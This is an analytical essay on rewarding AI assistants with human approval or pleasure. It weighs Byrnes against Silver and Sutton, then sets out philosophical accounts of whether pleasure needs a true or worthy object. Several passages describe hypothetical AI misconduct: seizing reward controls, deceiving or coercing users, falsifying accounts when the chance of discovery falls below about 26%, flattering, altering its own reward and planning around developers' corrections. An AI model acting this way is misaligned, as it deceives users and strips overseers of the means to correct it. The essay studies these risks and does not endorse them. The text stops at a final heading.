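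The dispute matters less for safety than it may seem. A robot that wants the button pressed has a reason to seize the button or control whoever presses it, even if it never touches the wire. An assistant that had come to want thumbs-ups could threaten or deceive users to get them without altering the log. Byrnes himself says his worries about such agents don't depend on whether they think explicitly about reward.

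An agent that cares about something other than its reward is not reassuring either. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which blunts the effect of opioids, to bring their rewards into line with what they want on reflection. We are glad when a person does this, but if an AI system altered its reward to protect its current aims, its developer would lose the main means of correcting it.

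### Rewards taken from the world

Reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents trained on experts' opinions of their actions cannot discover strategies that the experts fail to appreciate. They want future agents to get more of their reward from the world, learning from measured results over months or years. The possible rewards they list include exam results, profit, carbon dioxide levels, likes, and pleasure and pain. A user might report whether a cake was tasty or how much a headache hurts, and an assistant would learn from these reports to recommend better recipes or medicines.

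A single measure would make a poor general assistant, so the user's goal would determine which measures count. Someone who wanted to get fitter might have an assistant rewarded for their heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction would then adjust the mixture. In the simplest version, where the reward is a weighted sum of measured signals $s_i$, the scheme is

$$r_w = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad w^{*} = \arg\max_{w}\ \mathrm{Sat}(\pi_w)$$

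where $\pi_w$ is the policy that maximises $r_w$ and $\mathrm{Sat}$ is how satisfied the user says they are with it. Silver and Sutton would let a neural network combine the signals in more complicated ways.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that a reward that adapts to people's reactions has a safety benefit. If an agent started to turn the world into paperclips, people would show concern, and the reward could change before the agent used up the Earth's resources. An agent could also notice that it was causing distress and behave differently. The paper compares changing the reward to how people revise the goals they set for one another when someone games the system, and admits there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". It also acknowledges that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act on their own for long periods.

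Byrnes objects that a sufficiently capable agent would get these rewards by deceiving or coercing people. The assistant meant to make its user fitter could force them to exercise under threat and still score well on heart rate and step count. Adjusting the weights would not help if every available mixture rewarded something of this kind. Adding a penalty for signs of distress would give the agent a reason to prevent the signs, which it could do without preventing the distress.

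User satisfaction has the top position in Silver and Sutton's scheme, and it is itself an approval signal that an agent can act on. Suppose the founder's assistant runs the company's accounts. Honest accounts would earn it a satisfaction score of 0.7. False ones would earn 0.95 if the founder never found out and 0 if they did. If $p$ is the chance of discovery, an assistant that maximises satisfaction will falsify the accounts when

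$$0.95(1-p) > 0.7$$

which means when $p$ is below about 26%. A clumsy assistant, likely to be caught, would keep honest accounts. A better one would not, and the founder's ratings would improve when it started to cheat. Silver and Sutton's correction depends on people noticing that something is wrong, and the agent's growing skill makes this less likely.

Engineers already fix badly chosen rewards by watching what an agent does and editing the reward when they dislike it. This works well, and Byrnes expects it to keep producing impressive and profitable systems. He thinks this success would mislead developers for years, because the method would stop working once an agent could foresee the edits and plan around them. Making the reward depend only on the next hour would remove much of the incentive to scheme, but also the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

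He goes as far as saying that if such an agent seemed kind, we could be almost certain that it was pretending. His argument does not justify that much confidence. He relies mostly on examples of bad rewards, which cannot show that every mixture of signals is dangerous, and he himself believes that a safe reward function probably exists, though nobody has found it. He also assumes an agent whose motives come almost entirely from reinforcement. This fits the agents that Silver and Sutton describe, but it fits current chatbots much less well, because they learn much of their behaviour by imitating human writing. Developers should take his warning more seriously when more of a system's behaviour comes from pursuing measured results.

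Silver and Sutton's answer is weaker on the main point. They describe how a reward could change once people are unhappy with it, but they don't explain what would stop an agent from influencing those people.

### Approval as a human motive

People also seek approval, and most don't deceive and coerce everyone they meet. Byrnes thinks a safe reward probably exists, partly because at least some people seem to have good values. He proposes that the human brain has an innate "approval reward", which makes us feel good when someone paying attention to us seems pleased, and bad when they seem displeased. It also responds when we merely imagine what friends or people we admire would think. He thinks this happens thousands of times a day, including when we are alone.

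Byrnes describes human reward as depending partly on a person's own thoughts. This helps to explain why people take pride in keeping to a rule that nobody would catch them breaking. Someone who wins praise by cheating knows that the praise is based on a lie, and for many people this spoils it. Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button on seeing it follow the rules. Because the robot's reward depends on what the owner observes, Byrnes expects it to learn to want to be noticed following the rules, and to break them when nobody is watching.

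The founder's accountant can imagine how the founder would react on learning that the accounts were false, and that reaction matters to her now, even if it never happens. If she cared only about the founder's smile, false accounts would serve her as well as honest ones. Her motive therefore already includes something like the rough test of whether people would still approve after learning how someone had obtained their approval.

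The desire for approval also has worse effects. Byrnes links it to status-seeking and avoiding blame, and people who want a cruel group's approval may become cruel to get it. He estimates that about 1% of people are more or less sociopathic, and suspects that their approval reward is very weak. They can understand other people's feelings well enough to exploit them, so understanding alone does not produce decent behaviour. All of this rests on his own theory of how circuits deep in the brain produce social feelings, and he says he has not worked out the details.

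He has strong doubts about building the same thing into an AI. Nobody knows how to write such a reward in code, because nobody knows exactly how it works in people, and almost all the rewards in the research literature depend only on an agent's actions and their results. The human version may also work partly because people grow up with human bodies, at human speed, among other humans, which an AI would not. Developers might also leave it out if it made their systems less competitive.

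An AI would lack some of the constraints that keep people honest when they seek approval. People can't easily rewire their own brains, and someone who pretends to be a billionaire usually gets caught. A capable AI might be able to change its own reward or fool people for much longer. It might also not care whether approval came from humans. It could come to regard human opinion much as people regard the opinions of birds, or value only the approval of other AIs.

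Byrnes says he doesn't know whether an approval reward would fail in an AI. But his account suggests that counting thumbs-ups would not reproduce that reward, because a count doesn't record what the system believed when it earned them.

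## Does a pleasure need the right object to be good?

Two founders are delighted that their business plans are sound, and their delight is equally strong and lasts equally long. One plan is sound, but the other has a serious flaw that its founder never discovers. Both founders later drop their plans for family reasons, so the flaw does no harm. Philosophers would disagree about whether the mistaken founder's pleasure was worth as much as the other's.

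### The simple view

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) describes a simple picture in which pleasure is a single kind of feeling, and an experience is good to the extent that it contains this feeling. The object of a pleasure matters only because it causes the feeling. A friend's success, a false compliment and a hot bath can all produce it, and equal amounts are equally good whatever the source. Hedonism adds that nothing else is good in itself, but someone can accept the simple picture without hedonism and still value knowledge or friendship for their own sake.

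If a life contains pleasures with intensities $I_1, I_2, \dots$ lasting for times $t_1, t_2, \dots$, the value they give it is

$$V = \sum_i I_i\, t_i$$

The formula does not include truth or worthiness. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, accepted that even a malicious pleasure is therefore good in itself. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he considered a man who enjoys the thought of his enemy's pain, and wrote that "even this wretched pleasure, taken by itself, is good".

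The best defence of the simple view is that it calls the pleasure good only "taken by itself". Bentham could still condemn the man, because people who enjoy suffering tend to cause it, and the harm usually far outweighs their enjoyment. We learned to hate malice in a world where it has these effects, and we can't easily set that reaction aside when we imagine a case where nothing bad follows. False confidence like the mistaken founder's also usually ends badly, and this may be all that bothers us about it.

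A second argument compares pleasure with pain. Suppose a mother hears, wrongly, that her son has died. Until she learns the truth, her grief seems just as bad for her as it would be if the news were true. If a false belief doesn't make suffering less bad, a critic of the simple view has to explain why it should make pleasure less good.

Some pleasures also seem to have no object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can enjoy a nap or be in a good mood without being pleased about anything. It describes experiments in which people like a drink better after being shown a smiling face without being aware of seeing it. The good feeling apparently comes first, and the brain then attaches it to the next noticeable thing. If a feeling can move from one object to another, its object is not part of the feeling itself.

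The simple view's main weakness is that people have trouble finding the feeling. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick looked for a quality common to all his pleasures and found none. Gilbert Ryle, writing in the 1940s and 1950s, denied that enjoyment is a feeling at all and thought that enjoying an activity means doing it wholeheartedly. Defenders can answer that introspection is unreliable here, since concentrating on a feeling may weaken it. But then they can't also claim that the nature and value of pleasure are obvious to anyone who feels it.

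### Plato's false pleasures

In Plato's *Philebus* (trans. Fowler, 1925), Socrates argues against Protarchus, who holds that pleasure is the good. Socrates claims that pleasures can be true or false. A pleasure can be false only if it represents something, and Plato thinks pleasures do. Wolfsdorf (2020) explains that for Plato, the pain of a stubbed toe is an appearance of damage to the body. Pleasure is similarly a perception of the body or soul returning to its healthy state, as when a thirsty person drinks.

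Scholars usually find four kinds of false pleasure in Plato's *Philebus*. Strohl lists them in *A Unified Interpretation of the Varieties of False Pleasure in Plato's Philebus*, then questions one.

- Mistaken anticipation: a man pictures himself with a great deal of gold and enjoys the thought of spending it, but the gold will never come.
- Distorted size: a pleasure seems greater than it is because of its distance or because of a contrast with pain, just as we misjudge the size of things we see from too near or too far.
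- Mistaking calm for pleasure: someone whose pain has stopped thinks they are enjoying themselves, although they are in a neutral state.
- Mixed pleasure: someone scratches an itch, and the accompanying pain makes the relief seem more pleasant than it is.

Socrates also finds mixtures of pleasure and pain that belong to the soul alone. He says that when we laugh at a friend who wrongly thinks himself wise or handsome, we mix the pleasure of laughing with the pain of envy.

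Strohl doesn't think Plato counted mistaking calm for pleasure as a separate kind of false pleasure. Shaw's *Plato on Pleasure and Pain* reduces the list to two kinds. In the first, a false belief causes the pleasure, as when someone daydreams about gold he won't get. In the second, the pleasure causes a false belief, as when a hungry diner misjudges how pleasant his meal is. This difference presumably affects whether knowledge helps. The daydreamer's pleasure should end once he learns that no gold is coming, but a diner who knows that the contrast with hunger affects his judgment may still find the meal just as delicious.

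Protarchus objects that only the opinion is false in such cases. The daydreamer really is delighted, and "nobody would ever call the actual pleasure false". Socrates replies that someone with a false opinion really does hold that opinion. Really feeling a pleasure therefore doesn't settle whether it can be false, because a real mental state can misrepresent the world. He compares the soul to a book in which a scribe writes opinions and a painter illustrates them. If the scribe writes that gold is coming, the painter's picture of the man enjoying it is false too. On Strohl's reading, this vivid imagining is the pleasure itself, so the pleasure is false in much the same way as the belief.

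This reply works well for delight about something but less well for the diner, since many people think that a feeling is exactly as intense as it seems. In *A Story of Corruption*, Proios explains how Plato could deny this. If the diner's pleasure is a perception of a process in the body, it can make that process appear larger than it is. But someone who doesn't already believe that pleasure is a perception has little reason to agree.

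Van Zoonen (2025), in *Deceptive Pleasure in Plato's Republic*, reads Plato as making the bolder claim that a pleasant feeling is only part of a pleasure, which also needs an underlying process of restoration. On this reading, people can be wrong even when they say that they feel pleasure now. Erginel (2006), in *Plato on a Mistake about Pleasure*, also defends Plato's claim that such a mistake is possible. But a hedonist could accept Plato's use of the word "pleasure" and still say that the feeling is what makes life good, with or without restoration.

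### Pleasure as a perception of value

Protarchus also objects that, even if some pleasures are false, people call pleasures bad because of some other evil that comes with them, not because they are false. For example, a rival's pleasure in gloating over the founder's illness seems clearly bad, even though the founder really is ill and the rival has made no factual mistake.

In *The authority of pleasure and pain*, Matthew Evans (2004) takes the main claim of Plato's *Philebus* to be that pleasure is a fallible way of perceiving what is good in itself, rather than something good in itself. To enjoy something is to have it appear good to you, and the appearance can mislead, as when a straight stick looks bent in water. On this reading, the rival perceives the founder's illness as good, so the pleasure can be false even though the rival is right about all the medical facts.

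On this reading, making pleasure as such the goal of life is like making belief as such the goal of inquiry. An inquirer with that goal could count acquiring a thousand false beliefs as a success. Plato, as Evans reads him, still gives pleasure some authority, because it always gives us a reason to act on it. Other reasons may be stronger, just as they may be when we decide not to trust our eyes.

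Evans says his interpretation avoids the asceticism of much opposition to hedonism. Plato also leaves room for enjoyment in the *Philebus*, where his examples of true pleasures include the pleasures of learning and of beautiful colours and shapes. Szaif argues in *The Place of Flawed Pleasures in a Good Life* that Plato's theory even allows for some virtuous pleasures that involve pain or a mistake.

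Comfort is harder to explain on Evans's view. Suppose morphine makes a dying patient feel warm and at ease. The patient isn't recovering, so if the pleasure is a perception of recovery, it is false. A defender could say that the patient correctly perceives some other good, but the most obvious candidate is the comfort itself. This case favours the simple view, at least as an account of some pleasures.

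### Aristotle on activities and good judges

Aristotle rejects the idea that pleasure is a process of restoration. In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he explains that building a temple takes time and is incomplete until the end, whereas seeing is complete at every moment. Enjoyment is like seeing, because a pleasure doesn't have to finish before we have had it. In Book 7, he describes pleasure as the unimpeded activity of a natural ability. He says we can enjoy things while recovering from illness or hunger only because the part of us that has stayed healthy is active.

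In Book 10 of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle says that pleasure completes an activity, much as the bloom of youth comes to people in their prime. An activity is most pleasant when the ability it uses is in good condition and has the best object to work on. Someone with a trained ear who hears fine music should therefore enjoy listening more than someone with a poor ear or someone who hears a bad performance.

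Aristotle also thinks that different kinds of activity have different kinds of pleasure. The pleasure of learning makes us learn more, but the pleasure of one activity can interfere with another. He says that lovers of the flute can't follow an argument when they overhear someone playing. He concludes that enjoying a good activity is good and enjoying a bad one is bad. On this account, the rival's gloating and the sound founder's satisfaction are different kinds of pleasure, whereas the simple view treats them as amounts of the same thing.

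People disagree about what is pleasant, so Aristotle needs a standard. Food that tastes sweet to a healthy person may not taste sweet to someone with a fever, and we trust the healthy person's taste. Aristotle likewise makes the good person the measure of pleasure, so that what that person enjoys is truly pleasant.

This would be circular if a good person were defined only as someone who enjoys the right things. Aristotle defines good character independently, through virtues such as courage and justice, but that moves the disagreement to what counts as a virtue. John Stuart Mill, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, also objected to tying pleasure to good functioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops his objection with the example of a person with an excellent sense of smell, who perceives a stench more precisely than other people do but does not enjoy it more.

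Aristotle's phrase "pleasant without qualification" means pleasant by nature, or to someone in good condition. He contrasts this with sharp and bitter things, which people enjoy only while their nature is being restored. An unqualified reward signal does almost the opposite, counting every pleasure equally, including a sick person's enjoyment of bitter things.

Aristotle gives several reasons for denying that pleasure is the highest good. We would choose many things even if they brought no pleasure, such as sight, memory, knowledge and virtue. Nobody would choose to keep a child's mind for life, however much they enjoyed what children enjoy. He also contrasts a friend, who is concerned with our good, with a flatterer, who is concerned with our pleasure. If pleasure were all that mattered and the flatterer gave more of it, we would have no reason to prefer the friend, except that flattery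 may cause trouble later.

### Better pleasures and crueller ones

Mill was a hedonist, but in *Utilitarianism* (1861) he proposed that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. For him, one pleasure is of higher quality than another if almost everyone who knows both prefers it and would not give it up for any quantity of the other. Their preference must not come from a feeling of moral obligation. Mill expected them to prefer pleasures that use our intellect, imagination and moral feelings.

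Roger Crisp's *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997) shows why someone might want this distinction by imagining a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster that feels only mild pleasure but can live as long as you like. Suppose Haydn's 77 years contain 100,000 units of pleasure and the oyster gets one unit a year. On the simple formula, the oyster's life is better than Haydn's once it lasts more than 100,000 years. The distinction lets Mill say that no amount of the oyster's pleasure adds up to Haydn's.

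It is less clear that Mill can say this as a hedonist. If the judges prefer music because it is more pleasant, they are measuring quantity. If music is better for some other reason, such as the intelligence it takes to appreciate it, then something besides pleasure affects value. Mill might reply that quality is a feature of the pleasure itself, just as a sound has pitch as well as loudness. The judges' verdicts would then be evidence of quality, but weak evidence if educated people prefer educated pleasures partly out of pride. And a preference for music over oyster-like contentment doesn't help us judge between the two founders, who enjoy the same kind of thing.

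The approach of the Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano does apply to them. In *The Origin of Our Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (1889), he compared emotions with judgements. A judgement accepts or rejects something, and can be correct or incorrect. Brentano thought the same was true of loving and hating, in a broad sense that includes being pleased and displeased. He defined the good as what it is correct to love. Correctness here is about worth, so the rival's pleasure in the illness is incorrect even though the illness is real. Brentano held that pleasure in something bad is good as pleasure but bad as an incorrect emotion, so it may be more bad than good but is not purely bad.

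Critics can ask how we know which loves are correct. Brentano answers that we experience some loves as correct, just as we experience a self-evident judgement as more than a blind conviction. This answer will not persuade someone who enjoys cruelty and feels no doubt about it, and it is hard to see what else Brentano could tell them.

The English philosopher G. E. Moore, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), gave a different account of why cruel pleasure is bad. According to his principle of organic unities, the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. What he calls the value of something "on the whole" is

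$$V_{\text{on the whole}} = \sum_i V(\text{part}_i) + w$$

where $w$ is the extra value, positive or negative, that comes from how the parts combine. Suppose someone's suffering has a value of −10 and an onlooker's pleasure, considered in isolation, has a value of +4. Simple addition gives −6, so the onlooker's enjoyment makes the situation less bad. Moore counted enjoying another's pain as a great evil. To make the situation with the onlooker worse than the suffering alone, $w$ must be below −4.

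Bentham's defender has to accept the −6. If the onlooker watches from far away, tells no one and harms no one, the simple view implies that we should be slightly glad someone at least enjoyed the suffering. Most people find this repellent. The defender can repeat that our feelings about malice depend on its usual effects, but that seems a poor explanation of why we would rather the onlooker felt nothing.

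However, Moore's argument is about what makes the world better or worse, not what is good for the onlooker. Enjoying the spectacle may be good for the onlooker and still make the world worse. We seem to be angry at the gloating rival partly because the rival benefits from something so ugly. That complaint would make no sense if the pleasure were worthless to the rival.

### Feldman's adjusted hedonism

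The philosopher Fred Feldman tries to account for these objections within hedonism. In *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), he distinguishes pleasant sensations from attitudinal pleasure, which is being pleased about something. Like belief, attitudinal pleasure is directed at a state of affairs, and Feldman thinks that someone can have it without any special feeling. In his basic theory, when someone is pleased about something for its own sake, that pleasure is good in proportion to its amount.

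Since every such pleasure has an object, Feldman can adjust its value to suit that object. A truth-adjusted version gives more value to pleasure in something that is actually so. A desert-adjusted version gives more value to pleasure in something that deserves it. In a simplified form, if $a$ is the amount of pleasure, the two versions are

$$V_{\text{truth}} = \tau\, a, \qquad V_{\text{desert}} = \delta\, a$$

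where the weight $\tau$ depends on whether the object is real and $\delta$ on whether it is worthy. For illustration, let $\tau$ be 1 for a real object and 0.2 for an unreal one, and let $\delta$ be 1 for a worthy object and −0.5 for an unworthy one. Every pleasure in the table has an amount of 10.

| Pleasure | Unadjusted | Truth-adjusted | Desert-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder pleased that a sound plan is sound | 10 | 10 | 10 |
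| Founder pleased that a flawed plan is sound | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Rival pleased that the founder is ill, when this is true | 10 | 10 | −5 |
| Rival pleased that the founder is ill, when this is false | 10 | 2 | −5 |

The adjustment for truth affects the mistaken founder but not the well-informed rival. The adjustment for desert affects the rival but not the founder, because a plan's soundness is a good thing to be pleased about, even when the plan isn't sound. Someone troubled by both cases might multiply the two weights, which would give the rival's pleasure a value of −5 when the founder is ill and −1 when the rival has only heard a false rumour. Gloating probably doesn't become that much more acceptable when the gloater has the facts wrong, so multiplying the weights may not be the right way to combine the two adjustments.

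Many people object that these theories are no longer hedonism. The two founders feel the same pleasure, but under the truth-adjusted theory one founder's pleasure is worth five times as much as the other's. Only the truth about the plan differs between them, so truth seems to matter in its own right.

Feldman replies that in his theories, pleasures and pains are still the only things that give a life value. Truth changes how much a pleasure is worth but has no value on its own. If someone knows a thousand facts but takes no pleasure in any of them, those facts add no value to their life, because the formula multiplies the weight for truth by zero pleasure.

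This is a reasonable defence of the name where an adjustment only reduces a pleasure's value. It is harder to accept where $\delta$ is negative, because the rival's life would then go better with less pleasure in it, and hedonism usually means at least that pleasure is good. Many people were attracted to hedonism by the claim that how well someone's life goes depends only on what it is like from the inside, and these theories give up that claim, whatever we call them.

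Feldman's account of pleasure as an attitude also has problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that babies and puppies may lack the complex thoughts this attitude would require. A person dozing happily may not be pleased about any fact either. The encyclopedia also cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who pointed out that enjoying a ride with someone differs from enjoying the thought that one is riding with them. A person can enjoy either without the other, but both seem to involve the same attitude to the same fact.

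### Enjoying what is good

Hybrid theories say that a good life needs both pleasure and something worth enjoying. Hedonists claim that pleasure is what matters, and their opponents claim that it is things like knowledge, love and an awareness of beauty. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit suggested that perhaps each side has found only half of what matters and neither half has value without the other. Robert Adams, in *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), similarly held that human well-being consists mainly in enjoying what is excellent.

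Such theories differ from pluralism, which lets each good count separately. If $p$ is someone's pleasure and $g$ is the worth of what they do or know, two simple formulas show the difference:

$$V_{\text{plural}} = p + g, \qquad V_{\text{hybrid}} = p \times g$$

Medieval philosophers discussed a scholar who grasps something and welcomes it, but is too depressed to feel any pleasure. With $p = 0$ and $g = 8$, he scores 8 on the pluralist view and 0 on the hybrid theory. The scores are the same for pleasure that has no worthwhile object, where $p = 8$ and $g = 0$.

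It seems harsh to say that the scholar's understanding does nothing for him, and wrong to say that a baby gains nothing from a warm bath or a dying patient from morphine. A hybrid theorist can count bodily comfort as a worthwhile object, but then almost any harmless pleasure might qualify. Pluralists avoid these results but have to accept that the gloating rival gains something. They could add a penalty for unworthy pleasures, similar to Moore's $w$.

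### The experience machine

In the best-known argument against hedonism, Robert Nozick asks whether you would choose a life in which nearly all your pleasures have unreal objects. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he describes a machine that could stimulate your brain to give you any experiences you like. You would think and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. Every two years you would come out to choose the next two years' experiences, but inside you would believe that everything was really happening. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside.

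Nozick thought we would refuse to plug into the experience machine, and he gave three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be people of a certain sort, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. We want contact with a reality that people didn't make. He then imagined a transformation machine, which would first turn you into the sort of person you wanted to be, and a result machine, which would produce in the world any result you would have produced yourself. He thought something would still be missing, perhaps because we want to live our own lives rather than have machines live them for us.

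The experience machine argument against hedonism has two steps. First, the machine offers more pleasure than ordinary life, so if pleasure were all that mattered to how well our lives go, we should plug in. Second, we have good reason to refuse, so something else must matter. A hedonist can deny that we have good reason to refuse while accepting that most people would.

In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard tested one explanation for the refusal. People often prefer the situation they are already in, and entering Nozick's machine would mean leaving the life they know. De Brigard reversed the choice by asking participants to imagine learning that they had been living in a machine all along and could either stay or return to reality. When he told them that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay. When he told them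 that they were rich artists living in Monaco, only about half wanted to leave. Opinion was also divided when he told them nothing about their real lives.

If people refused to plug into the machine only because they value reality, far more participants should have chosen to leave it. Attachment to the status quo therefore probably explains part of the reluctance to plug in. But about half the participants chose a real life they knew nothing about, even though it promised no extra pleasure and a pure hedonist would have had no clear reason to leave. Those who stayed might also have been attached to their friends in the machine, whom they had always taken to be real.

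Dan Weijers tried to remove more of this bias in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014). When he gave participants a version of Nozick's choice, 84% refused the machine. He then described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, and asked which life would be best for the stranger from now on. Slightly over half chose the machine in this version, where both lives were familiar to the stranger and the participants were not deciding their own future. Weijers also found that many people who refused Nozick's offer gave reasons that the story rules out, such as the risk that the machine would break down.

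These results weaken the claim that almost everyone rejects the machine once they understand the offer. They don't show that hedonism is true, since a large minority still preferred reality for the stranger, and majority opinion doesn't settle what is good for someone. Hedonists sometimes explain the remaining preference by saying that staying in touch with reality usually helps people get pleasure and avoid pain, so we learn to want it for its own sake. That may be right, but evolution also gave us our liking for pleasure, and hedonists don't think this makes pleasure worthless.

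The machine also tests only one way an object of pleasure can be wrong. The novels and friendships it simulates aren't real, but they would be worthy objects if they were. Someone could refuse to plug in and still agree with Bentham about the man who enjoys his enemy's real pain.

### Can we tell by feeling it that pleasure is good?

Hedonists often say that anyone who feels pleasure can tell that it is good without a theory. Ancient hedonists pointed to infants, who seek pleasure before anyone has taught them what to value. The Stoics answered that an infant's first impulses are towards things that keep it alive, such as food, and that pleasure is a by-product of getting them. Watching what infants pursue can't easily settle the dispute, especially since wanting something and liking it can each occur without the other.

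Neil Sinhababu makes a more careful case in *The Epistemic Argument for Hedonism*. People disagree deeply about morality, so most of the ways they form moral beliefs must be unreliable. But introspection is a fairly reliable guide to what our experiences are like, and Sinhababu thinks it shows that pleasure is good, much as it shows that a patch of yellow looks bright. If introspection is the only reliable way to learn what is good, we have grounds to believe that pleasure is good, but not that truth or worthy objects have separate value.

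Sidgwick's experience raises a problem for this argument. He found no single felt quality in his pleasures and defined pleasure as feeling that a person apprehends as desirable at the time. If careful observers can't tell by introspection whether pleasure is one feeling, many or none, it is hard to trust introspection about something as difficult as goodness. Sinhababu could reply that pleasure's goodness is easier to notice than its other features. But apprehending a feeling as desirable may only mean that it seems desirable, and things can seem desirable when they are not.

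Proios finds a similar warning in the *Philebus*. Hedonists like best to cite intense bodily pleasure, which makes people shout and leap and call whoever has most of it happiest. Socrates thinks the pain mixed with such pleasures makes them seem much larger. Fever patients, for example, take more pleasure in drinking because they are thirstier. On this reading, hedonists form a false belief about value because they trust a misleading perception. Looking more closely at the pleasure would not correct the belief, since they can't feel the distortion.

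Proios's diagnosis relies on Plato's view that pleasures are perceptions, a view hedonists reject. It also fits intense, mixed pleasures much better than quiet ones such as enjoying a smell or being in a good mood. A hedonist could give up the claim that scratching an itch is wonderful and still say that a good mood feels good.

Even if introspection shows that pleasure is good, it can't show that nothing else is, because it only reveals our own experiences. It also can't show whether one founder's pleasure is better than the other's, because the two feel the same and differ only in the plans. Someone who thinks value must be something we can feel will conclude that they are equally good, but anyone who agrees with Evans's Plato will expect them to feel the same, since a false perception can look exactly like a true one.

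## What would each account of pleasure have a reward measure?

An assistant rewarded only for its users' delight would get the same reward from a founder whose plan is sound as from an equally delighted founder who is mistaken about theirs. Whether that is a fault depends on what makes pleasure good, and each account of pleasure implies a different training target.

| Account | Target | What developers must measure | Failure it rules out | New problem |
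|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple view | Felt pleasure | How good people feel, and for how long | Reward for use that nobody enjoys | No instrument reads pleasure directly |
| Truth-adjusted hedonism | Pleasure in what is so | Pleasure, its object, and whether the object is real | Full reward for delight in false praise | Someone must judge what is true |
| Desert-adjusted hedonism | Pleasure in what merits it | Pleasure, its object, and the object's worth | Reward for gloating | Someone must judge what is worthy |
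| Mill | Pleasures that experienced judges prefer | The preferences of people who know both pleasures | Reward for pleasures that only a novice would choose | Choosing judges who don't share a prejudice |
| Aristotle | Good activity, with pleasure as a sign of it | How well people think and act | Reward for pleasure without achievement | A standard of good activity |

These targets are inferences from what Bentham, Mill, Aristotle and Feldman thought valuable, since none of them was proposing rewards for machines. Some recent work does connect theories of well-being with AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) discusses what it would take to align an assistant with hedonism or rival theories, and *Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) builds a reward from a psychological theory of human growth.

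### The three replies again

In the worked example with Gans's numbers, each of the assistant's replies to the flawed business plan has a true quality and a spurious score. Here, the spurious score represents how much the founder enjoys the reply, and the true quality represents how well the founder thinks about the plan afterwards. As before, pleasure in something unreal counts for a fifth of its amount.

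| Reply | Simple view | Truth-adjusted | Desert-adjusted | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful criticism | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Bland reply | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Lavish praise | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Adjusting for truth cuts the reward for praise, because the founder is pleased that the plan is sound when it isn't. But the bland reply now scores highest, because the founder enjoys its politeness, which is real, slightly more than hearing about the flaw. The adjustment removes most of the reward for flattery but doesn't give the assistant a reason to say anything unwelcome.

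Adjusting for desert makes no difference here, because a sound plan is a worthy thing to be pleased about. This reward would discourage an assistant from helping people gloat, but it would encourage flattery as much as the simple reward would.

Mill's view gives a ranking instead of numbers. His judges might be people who have started businesses both after flattery and after honest criticism, and they would probably prefer what the criticism made possible. But Mill requires almost all of them to agree, and InstructGPT's contractors often disagreed when they compared replies. People whose businesses survived honest criticism may also be easier to find than people who gave up because of it.

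On Aristotle's view the criticism wins, and the founder's pleasure is only evidence that the thinking went well. The strength of that evidence is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{pleased} \mid \text{thinking well})}{P(\text{pleased} \mid \text{thinking badly})}$$

Suppose 60% of founders who have thought well about their plans end the conversation pleased, compared with 30% of those who have thought badly. Learning that a founder is pleased then doubles the odds that they thought well. If training teaches the assistant to please 90% of the second group and still 60% of the first, learning this instead cuts those odds by a third, so pleasure becomes weak evidence that the founder thought badly. Developers who treat pleasure as evidence would therefore do better to monitor it than to train on it. The same applies to Evans's reading of Plato, on which pleasure is a fallible perception of value.

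### Judges of truth and merit

A reward adjusted for truth needs something to decide whether the founder's plan really is sound. Suppose a person reads the conversation and decides, and misses the flaw with probability $\varepsilon$. The average reward for praise is then

$$0.2(1-\varepsilon) + 1.0\,\varepsilon = 0.2 + 0.8\,\varepsilon$$

Praise earns a higher average reward than the bland reply once the judge misses the flaw more than one time in eight. Real judges can miss flaws much more often, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did when a trained model argued for wrong answers.

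The developer could hire a second judge to check the first, but then someone has to check the second. If the final verdict is always the one people approve of, the reward is still an approval signal. The assistant now gains reward by convincing the founder's judge instead of pleasing the founder.

The regress is harmless where it ends in a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A program either returns the right output or doesn't, and a bank statement shows how much money the founder has. Some of the business plan can be checked in the same way, such as whether the projected income covers the projected costs. Nobody can check until later whether customers will buy the product, and it may never be possible to check whether the venture is worth leaving a good job for.

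Even a factual check is inadequate if it leaves out what matters, as when faulty programs passed simple tests in Wen and colleagues' study. Imperfect human judges can be good enough if their mistakes are unrelated to how appealing a reply is.

Since facts can end the regress, developers have a reason to keep judgements of fact apart from judgements of value. Gans proves that, under a condition on how the value of information declines, training a model to predict without built-in preferences is at least as good for every decision as training it with them. A developer could train a model on business records to forecast whether businesses survive, and decide afterwards how much the founder's pleasure should count. The result assumes that users then apply the best decision rule, but a founder hoping for good news may not do so.

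No record like the bank statement can show whether something merits pleasure. Nearly everyone agrees that it is bad to enjoy a rival's illness, and a reward could be based on that agreement with little risk. People disagree about enjoying cruel jokes or a competitor's bankruptcy, so in those cases the reward would reflect the values of whoever judged. Gabriel and colleagues raise the same difficulty for objective list theories, which say that certain things are good for people whatever they feel about them. Someone has to write the list and decide whether to overrule people who disagree with it.

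### Why a hedonist might not reward a pleasure signal

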